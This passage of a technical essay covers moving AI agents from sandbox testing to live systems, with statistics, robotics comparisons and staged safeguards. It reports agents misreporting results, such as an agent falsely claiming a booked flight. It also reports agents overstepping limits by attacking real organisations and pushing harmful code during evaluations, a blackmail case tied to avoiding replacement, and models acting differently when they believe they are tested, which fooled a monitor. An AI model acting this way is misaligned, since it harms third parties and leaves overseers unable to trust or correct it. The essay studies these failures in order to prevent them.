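Facts invented by the simulated user did more damage. When one agent reported that it could not find the flight booking it had tried to make, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, which the agent then relied on. Another simulated user said it would book the flight itself, so the agent stopped before finishing the task. These inventions were more common in early versions, and giving the user model more background information reduced them.

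In another flight-booking run, the agent itself made up the result. It clicked the payment button, and the tool's reply included advice to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent didn't take one, but reported that the payment had gone through. A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, claimed to see a reservation page that did not appear in any tool output, and created two events marked "confirmed" in a real Google calendar. Anyone who shares such a calendar may plan around flights that nobody has booked. A tester who checked only whether the calendar tool worked would have found no problem.

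### Simulated users compared with people

Two studies replaced the simulated user with people in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

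The simulated customers were easier to deal with. The figures below, for GPT-4o, show the share of the customer's messages with each feature:

| Feature | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

GPT-4o is an old model, but more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

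Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had succeeded. People said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the benchmark marked as successes. The benchmark checks the final database, which does not record whether the customer got what she wanted. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark's tasks.

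Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but these averages hide large errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

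Part of the first difference is probably chance. An agent with a 25% chance of succeeding at a task has a 24% chance of failing it five times in a row, so tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will tend to look easier when tested again. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because 60% is near the middle of the scale.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Tests with a simulated customer predicted its results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of a sample of 45 with a simulated customer. A developer who studies only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on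 the agent's tool calls and too little on misunderstandings.

Simulated users can be improved, but it is not obvious how. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions based on their findings, some habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. They recommend testing broadly with simulators and running a smaller set of the same tasks with people. Even the people in their study were playing a role, with invented orders and none of their own money at stake. The retailer's customers would be dealing with their own balances, and they can also talk to each other. Tests of single conversations would not show what happens if a rumour spreads that the retailer is closing accounts because it is short of money, when thousands of owners with active accounts may try to withdraw at once.

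### No reset

Sandbox runs all start from the same clean state, but the live system starts each task in whatever condition the last one left it.

Suppose the agent leaves a wrong balance behind in 1% of its daily runs. The sandbox starts every run from a clean state, so these errors don't carry over. If nobody corrects them on the live system, there is a 63% chance that it contains at least one wrong balance after 100 days. The agent may then calculate a refund from that balance.

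A backup covers only one of the systems involved, so restoring it is not equivalent to a reset. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup before Railway recovered the lost data. Customers who had joined since that backup was made were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the records.

The retailer could harm itself in a similar way. If the agent refunds the $35 balance on each of 5,000 accounts and then starts making mistakes, an engineer may restore the previous night's database backup. This brings back all 5,000 balances, but the payment provider has already sent the money, so the owners can also spend the same $175,000 in the shop.

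Roboticists notice this problem early because someone has to put things back by hand after every real trial. They can return the robot to its starting position, but they can't undo damage such as a broken vase.

Testers can catch part of this by running a container through a hundred tasks without resetting it and by testing recovery. If the sandbox restores the retailer's database but leaves the simulated payment provider unchanged, testers would find the $175,000 problem in an afternoon. No sandbox can show what it takes to get real money back from 5,000 people, so the retailer would need to check every restored balance against the provider's refund records before letting customers log in again.

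## Confusing a test with the real system

An agent may respond differently to the same tool replies if it believes they come from a test. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of benchmarks, safety tests and invented companies. If every customer in the retailer's sandbox is called "Test User", the agent may conclude that the accounts are fake and that closing them hurts nobody. This is barely a problem in ordinary robot simulation, because a robot's policy may react to differences between simulated and real images but has no concept of a test without real consequences.

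If an agent believes it is being tested and is right, the developer learns how it behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves with real customers. If it is wrong because somebody has connected the sandbox to a live system, it can harm real people it believes are simulated. The people running the test can also mistake a live system for a simulated one. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations.

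### How recognition biases a safety estimate

Suppose the retailer tests whether its agent will erase records that a court has ordered it to keep. The agent erases them in 10% of the runs it identifies as real and 1% of the runs it identifies as tests. It identifies the sandbox as a test 80% of the time, so the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while the live rate is 10%. Repeating the test ten thousand times would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the live rate.

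In general, let h_s be the rate of harm when the agent treats the situation as simulated and h_r the rate when it treats it as real. Let q_test and q_live be the shares of sandbox and live runs in which it treats the situation as simulated. If h_s and h_r are the same in both places, then

```
H_test = q_test · h_s + (1 − q_test) · h_r
H_live = q_live · h_s + (1 − q_live) · h_r

H_test − H_live = (q_test − q_live) · (h_s − h_r)
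```

The bias disappears if the agent is as likely to suspect a test in the real system as in the test itself. OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT conversations came close to meeting this condition. The bias also disappears if the agent behaves the same way whatever it believes, as when a model remarks that a scenario seems artificial and then carries on as usual.

An agent can also look worse in the sandbox than it is in live use, because it thinks the money is fake and is careless with it. If the 1% and 10% above are swapped, the rate is 8.2% in the sandbox and 1% in live use.

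Keeping only the runs in which the agent shows no sign of recognising the test does not remove the bias if the agent sometimes recognises the test silently. Suppose it recognises the test in 80 of every 100 runs but mentions this in only 60. Half of the remaining 40 runs are silent recognitions, so the failure rate across those 40 is 5.5%, still well below 10%.

In one scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused this difference, because the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote. An odd detail in some runs, for example, may have prompted both the remark about a test and the better behaviour.

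This bias affects results from live use much less. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

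### Anthropic's six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems.

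All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released products.

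| Model | What it reached | How it explained this | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared the fictional target's name | Real, but part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry | Possibly real, then simulated | Published harmful code, which 15 real systems ran |
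| Internal research model (one run) | One company's online application | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped after recognising that the target was real |

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the code would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. When automated security scanners installed the code, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

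Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review covered every run that might have had a connection, whether or not the model found the connection or had any reason to use it, so this rate is not the chance that a model will attack a live system it can reach.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It also thought more advanced models might respond better, since only the newest of the three had stopped. By September, it had withdrawn its judgment that the failures were closer to operational. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would stop it, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

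The evidence for a pattern has weakened too. When Anthropic replayed the point at which the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so it may well have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for ending it did not work. The model tried to end the task seven more times. Between those attempts, it broke into an unrelated third party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

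A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models in one of Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and a model that had been told it was offline broke into the site. SC Media reports that Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers.

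### AISI's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
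|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

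AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes, including the difficulty of the task and a faulty prompt that, in some runs, made the task look impossible without going outside the intended limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. These causes do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the limits.

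Mythos 5 was clearly the worst of the models, but its rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is less certain than it would be if the runs had been independent. The live internet did not reset between runs, so the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Replays avoid this problem. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives figures from Anthropic's own analysis of 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 13% for three other models, all starting from the same point in the transcript.

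In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but its agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The models in Irregular's tests had no such barrier, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction because they did not "escape".

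The three cases also need different remedies. A check of the network settings could have revealed Irregular's open connection. AISI knew about its connection and needed tighter limits on how agents could use it. At OpenAI, the settings were as intended but the isolation failed, so a developer in that position needs more barriers and a person or program ready to stop the run.

### Changing the evidence

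To find out whether a model's beliefs affect its actions, researchers can change the evidence and see what happens. Anthropic did this with the transcripts of its incidents:

1. Cut the transcript shortly before a harmful action.
2. Edit the text so that the system looks more real or more artificial, or so that the limits of the task are clearer.
3. Let the model continue. If it makes further tool calls, a second Claude model writes the replies.
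4. Have a language model check what the continuation says about the system and whether the agent acts against it.

The researchers decide which replays contain the new evidence, which avoids the problem of a model sorting its own runs. The table shows the share of replays in which the model carried on.

| Model | Added to the transcript | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | about 45% | about 45% |
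| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the system is real | 94.5% | 0% |

The signs of a live system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted against outside systems as often as before.

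Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence that it was real did not change its behavior. It behaved better when the transcript made clear that it had no permission. A tester who checked only whether the agent treated the system as real would have missed its assumption about permission, which did affect its behavior.

Mythos 5 abandoned its plan when it was told explicitly in a tool reply that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. AISI's experiments are less reassuring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They report similar results for other models from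 several companies.

*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, describes one of these experiments. The researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall.

The position of a warning may explain part of the difference. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope for its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated them. A fact in a summary of past work may lose influence in the same way, though neither group tested this directly.

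### Stated and actual beliefs

These experiments also cast doubt on a model's own account of what it believes. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool replies from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but seems to have read them differently once it had committed to a plan.

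The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask whether its actions were having real effects, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, compared with 27% when it was promised that its answer was a private note. Studies that compare runs by the model's stated belief, including Anthropic's from 2025, may therefore not be sorting them by what the model believes.

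An agent that mistakes a real system for a test can also mislead a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

### Harm only when the model says "simulation"

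Anthropic also recreated its own incidents and AISI's in simulations where a language model simulates the environment and tries to elicit bad behaviour. In 150 runs of the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 33%.

In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. This reverses the pattern from 2025, when Claude Opus 4 behaved worse if it said the situation was real. The tasks probably explain the reversal. Nobody had asked Claude Opus 4 to blackmail anyone, but a model in a capture-the-flag exercise has been told to attack, and one of its main reasons to hold back is that the target might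 be real.

A model that does harm only when it believes nobody will be hurt can still do harm in live use if it mistakes the live system for a simulation. In the formula above, h_r is then zero and the live rate is q_live · h_s. Suppose a model calls its environment a simulation in 60% of sandbox runs and does harm in half of those, so the sandbox harm rate is 30%. If it also called its environment a simulation in 10% of live runs and did harm in half of those, the live rate would be 5%. Sandbox runs give no estimate of that 10%, and Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume it is small. Even on the live internet, its reasoning described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions.

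According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models' better results came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to live systems if it came from training, but some of it may disappear there if it came from awareness of the evaluation.

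Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. But these figures are based on what the models wrote, so the models may also have recognized a simulation without mentioning it. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because the models were in fact in a simulation and some of the messages from "people" may have sounded machine-written.

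Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it behaved badly on the live internet. A harmful sandbox run then shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in live use.

### A simulator has no motor attached

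In a physics simulator, a command to bend a knee is only a number in the computer's memory, so a policy that exploits the simulator's errors cannot physically hurt anyone. To move a real leg, an engineer has to connect a robot, switch on its power and run the software that sends current to its motors.

A software agent's request to refund $35 is the same message in a sandbox as on the live system. It uses the same protocol and often the same address, and only the network settings determine where it goes. In Google's Mirror Dimension, for example, the agent visits ordinary web addresses and its requests are intercepted. If the interception fails and the connection is open, the next click reaches the real site.

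This confusion can have consequences even without hacking. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article, summarises Anthropic's later disclosure that its agents took unintended actions on outside websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder through an online form, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. A copy of either form would have accepted the same text without affecting anyone.

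Someone in a robotics laboratory would probably notice if a command meant for the simulator moved a real arm. Similar mistakes in software are much harder to notice. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Software agents also look for ways around obstacles, whereas a walking policy does not look for other motors to control. The isolation of a software sandbox therefore has to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it, as well as accidents.

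Robotics has exceptions. A hardware rig may contain real moving parts, and a team that uses the same control software for a simulator and a robot on the same network could send a command to the wrong one. Engineers can guard against this by cutting power to the motors. A tester can similarly disconnect an agent's container from all outside networks, but then the agent cannot download tools or contact real services. Diario TI notes that a completely closed environment may also keep testers from seeing what an attacker could do with the agent.

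Testers can check the sandbox's isolation without relying on the prompt or the agent by sending a harmless request from inside the sandbox to a server they own and confirming that it never arrives. They can also avoid accidental matches with real companies by using web addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, the agent may infer from such an address that it is in a test. Testers who want a more natural name would have to register it, so that a stray request reaches them and not a stranger.

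### Telling agents that everything is simulated

Many training and test environments are simulated, and the agents in them may learn to expect this. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about one in 4,000 reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or program was fake. In one case, it used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that the task was only a sandbox.

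The model correctly assumed it was in a sandbox in those episodes, so nobody was harmed and it saw no example of what happens when that assumption is false. But this behaviour became less common during training, so Anthropic found no clear sign that the training had rewarded it.

A simple calculation shows how strong the expectation could become. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 situations in an agent's experience were simulated, and it now sees a sign that is 100 times more common on live systems. The probability that the system is live is

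```
P(live) = (1 × 100) / (1 × 100 + 999 × 1) ≈ 9%
```

On these figures, the agent would be wrong to attack even though a simulation is more likely. If completing the task earns 1 point and harming a real company loses 100, a 9% chance that the target is real gives attacking an expected value of 1 − 0.09 × 100, or about −8 points. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

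Testers accused of teaching agents a bad habit can reasonably reply that tests need fictional targets. They can't let an agent practise on a real company without that company's consent. If the prompt said the target might be real, a well-behaved agent could refuse, and the tester would learn nothing about its capabilities. Cybersecurity exercises also include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic-looking target doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

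When the target is fictional, the prompt can list the systems that the agent may attack and tell it to treat all others as real and off limits, instead of claiming that everything is fictional. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. The experiments with Opus 4.7 support this, but AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and agents still went outside them. A list is also less useful if the agent stops following it after a few turns.

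Agents also need to be allowed to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript with an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Training can encourage the same restraint. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks of this general kind, including some impossible ones that rewarded only accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, its median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

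The retailer can apply this without telling its agent whether the accounts are real. It can write, "Close only the accounts in this list, treat every other system as live, and stop if you cannot finish." This instruction still applies if someone forgot to disconnect the payment provider.

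## Moving from the sandbox to live access in stages

The retailer eventually has to connect the payment provider on purpose, but it can widen the agent's access in stages, so that early mistakes on the live system stay small and someone notices them. Engineers put robots into service in much the same way.

### How engineers commission a robot

*SLIM* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm on its back that drops cubes into baskets, using policies trained entirely in simulation. The team first got the arm working on a table and the legs working without the arm, and combined them only when both had transferred well. They attached a leash in case the robot fell, and removed it once the policy was more reliable. One button ended a run, and the robot stopped by itself if the network connection failed. The camera mount was designed to break in a fall to protect the camera.

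Factories follow more formal rules. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second while a worker programs a robot from within its reach. The worker holds a three-position switch that lets the robot move only in the middle position, so letting go or clenching stops it. Fences or light sensors protect everyone else, and robots meant to touch people have limits on power and force. Engineers also test the robot with the site's power supply and machinery before it starts work. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing, not in normal operation.

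Most of these precautions have a counterpart for the retailer's agent:

| Robot | Software agent | What the retailer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on, motors off | Read-only access | Whether the agent finds and understands live records |
| Comparison with a human operator | Proposed actions compared with an employee's | Whether the agent's decisions are sound on real accounts |
| Cleared area | Disposable live accounts | How the real services respond |
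| Low speed and force | Spending and rate limits | How often the agent fails on customers' accounts |
| Hold-to-run switch | Approval for irreversible actions | Which harmful steps the agent would take |
| Emergency stop | Withdrawal of the agent's credentials | Whether someone can halt the agent, and what it leaves unfinished |
| Leash | Delayed commits and undo | What it costs to repair a mistake |

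### Watching before acting

With read-only access, the retailer can check whether its live database marks the two disputed estates at all. Read-only access is a weaker safeguard than switching off a robot's motors, because the agent could still do harm by pasting a customer's address into a web search or, as PocketOS's agent did, finding a key to another system.

Next, the agent can record what it would do with each account while an employee handles the same accounts without seeing its proposals. If they agree on 480 of 500 accounts, a supervisor can focus on the other 20, although the agent and the employee may have made the same mistake on some of the 480. *SLIM* reports a similar comparison with a robot, in which an expert steering by the robot's camera view alone completed 75.0% of the tasks and the policy completed 78.3%.

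The comparison is easier for software. A walking policy that never moves the robot's legs provides no evidence about its second step, whereas the agent can propose a decision on one account without affecting another. Within a single account, though, the agent has the same problem as the robot. Because it never sends a refund, it never receives a "pending" status, and the retailer can't tell whether it would pay the refund twice.

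### Limiting the damage

To see how the agent handles replies from the live services, the retailer can open disposable accounts with $1 in each and have the agent close them. A fence keeps a robot away from people whatever it does, but the agent could close a customer's account by mistake, since that account may differ from a disposable one only by its number. The retailer should therefore restrict the agent's login to the disposable accounts instead of just listing them in the prompt. New accounts also lack the gift cards and expired bank cards that cause trouble in old ones, so this test can miss those problems.

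The agent can then start on customers' accounts with a limit of, say, 10 refunds and $350 a day. The limit also caps the money that the agent can wrongly refund:

```
largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices
```

If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the retailer loses at most $1,050 in refunds. The payment provider or a separate program has to enforce the limit, because an agent could ignore a limit written in its prompt.

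Low speed reduces risk more for a robot than for an agent. A robot arm moving at a quarter of its normal speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, so any collision is much milder. An agent that works slowly makes fewer mistakes per day, but each mistake does just as much harm. If it closes one of the disputed accounts, it destroys the same evidence whether it closes 10 accounts a day or 10,000. A low limit also hides problems that depend on volume, such as mail services treating the retailer as a spammer, so the retailer should raise the limit gradually.

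### Approval for irreversible actions

The retailer can require a person to approve any action that would do serious harm even once, but deciding which actions those are is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, with rules that also account for a call's arguments. They tested an approval guard based on this scale on recorded runs. In the 29 runs where they could link an attack to a particular action, the guard flagged that action for approval every time, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing flagged it in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

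The ratings are less settled. An AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, but only 75 of them matched those in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. If a rating is wrong, the guard may allow an irreversible action without confirmation.

With an approval request, as with the three-position switch, nothing happens unless a person actively allows it. But a worker holding the switch can see the arm, while a reviewer sees only "Close account 4471" and nothing about the nephew's gift card. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 closures would take about 167 hours to review, and a bored reviewer may start approving them without looking. The retailer could ask for approval only when an account has a gift card or a legal note, but it would have to know in advance which details matter.

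### Stopping the agent

Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it is hazardous for a walking humanoid. An industrial arm bolted to the floor comes to rest when it loses power, whereas a humanoid falls over because it is safe only while its controller keeps it balanced. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

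Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at the time. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a network to estimate

```
V_stop(x) = P( robot reaches a stable stance without failing | stop begins in state x )
```

where failing includes falls and forbidden collisions. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot starts its stopping routine early, while it still can.

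As with the humanoid, and unlike the arm, stopping the retailer's agent partway through a task can cause harm. The retailer can halt it by withdrawing its credentials, but if the agent has just closed account 4471 and not yet refunded it, the customer has neither an account nor her money. The retailer could require the agent to refund each account and wait for confirmation before closing it, so that a person can take over at any point. A humanoid that stops in time ends up standing safely, but stopping the agent does not recall a sent email or cancel refunds already in the provider's queue.

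Restarting also needs care. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor, the new signal caused the robot to resume, and it struck him. Ding and colleagues' system requires a manual reset before the robot can move again. Without a similar rule, an agent that lost its connection overnight could resume in the morning using an hours-old list of dormant accounts.

### Delayed commits and undo

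A delayed commit holds a change for a set time before it takes effect, like Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions. The retailer could hold refunds in a queue until the evening and emails in an outbox for an hour. The delay helps only if someone can catch the error during the wait. An employee checking the queue may spot a $3,500 refund to an account that held $35. But the person most likely to notice a misaddressed email is its recipient, who won't see it until the delay is over.

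Once an incorrect change has taken effect, somebody has to reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. A compensating action may not restore the original state. The retailer can reopen an account, but it has to ask the customer to return the $35, and it can only follow a mistaken email with a correction.

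To make calls easier to undo, *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services include the conditions for undoing a call in each reply, such as a deadline. A service that calls others would pass on the earliest deadline. Suppose the payment provider allows cancellations for two hours and the database can restore a closed account for 14 days. The retailer then has two hours to undo the whole task, or no time if the agent has already sent the email. It should therefore have the agent send the email last, after the two hours have passed.

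*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but only some changes to the outside world are reversible. Cutting back the context alone can make things worse. For example, an agent that has already refunded a customer may lose its record of the refund and issue it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt.

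Much of this research deals with files and processes. *Cordon* (2026), for example, reports a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds over 15 trials and measures success by the differences left in the file system. Among the systems surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability, and rollback of outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

Even reversible changes may be hard to undo later. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on what state the software had saved beforehand and what had changed since.

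A leash catches a robot whatever makes it fall, but programmers have to write a separate undo procedure for each service. An undo procedure can restore a deleted database record exactly, though, while a leash can't repair anything the robot breaks. If the retailer has tested an undo procedure on disposable accounts, the harm from a mistake becomes more predictable, but the procedure doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes.

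### Correcting sandbox results with live trials

The stages with live actions also produce data that the retailer can use to correct its sandbox results. It takes a random sample of tasks, copies each account into the sandbox just before the agent handles it, and runs the task in both places. Then

```
estimate = sandbox mean + mean paired difference (live − sandbox)

standard error = √( s_d² / n  +  s_f² / N )
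```

n is the number of paired tasks, N the number of sandbox runs, s_d the standard deviation of the paired differences, and s_f the standard deviation of the sandbox results. The second term under the root is negligible when N is large.

Suppose the agent fails in 2.0% of 10,000 sandbox runs, and the retailer pairs 200 randomly chosen tasks:

| | Fails live | Succeeds live |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the sandbox | 3 | 0 |
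| Succeeds in the sandbox | 5 | 192 |

The difference is 1 for five tasks and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 2.5%. The corrected failure rate is 2.0% + 2.5% = 4.5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The 200 live results alone would give 4.0%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Without the sandbox, the retailer would need about 310 live trials to get the standard error down to about 1.1 points.

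The correction works because the three tasks that failed in the sandbox also failed live. If they had been different from the eight that failed live, the estimate would still be 4.5%, but the standard error would rise to about 1.7 points, and the retailer would do better to ignore the sandbox.

Running the sandbox a million more times would barely help in either case, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. With only five disagreements, the standard error is itself rough. The exact 95% interval for five out of 200 is 0.8% to 5.7%. If no task fails only in the sandbox, that would put the live failure rate between about 2.8% and 7.7%.

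### The same correction in robotics

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this correction for a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They had trained one policy to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored it on 60 objects in both reality and simulation, and on up to 700 more in simulation only. The paired scores correlated at 0.72. The correction narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved just over a quarter of the real trials.

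For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving about 20%. Without one of the four starting positions, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the saving fell to zero. That position was difficult in simulation and in reality. The simulator could apparently distinguish it from the easier ones but couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble at the other positions. Similarly, the retailer's sandbox might show that funded accounts are harder than empty ones without showing which funded accounts will go wrong.

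Badithela and colleagues also reused objects to increase the number of simulated trials to 50,000. With their more efficient method, the interval stopped narrowing within 5,000 simulated trials because the 60 pairs limited how narrow it could get. Their statistical guarantee holds only if the paired and extra objects come from the same population. The extra objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

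Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight, so that a poor simulator has less influence. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

```
Var = (1/n) · ( 1 − ρ² · k / (k + n) ) · Var(real results)
```

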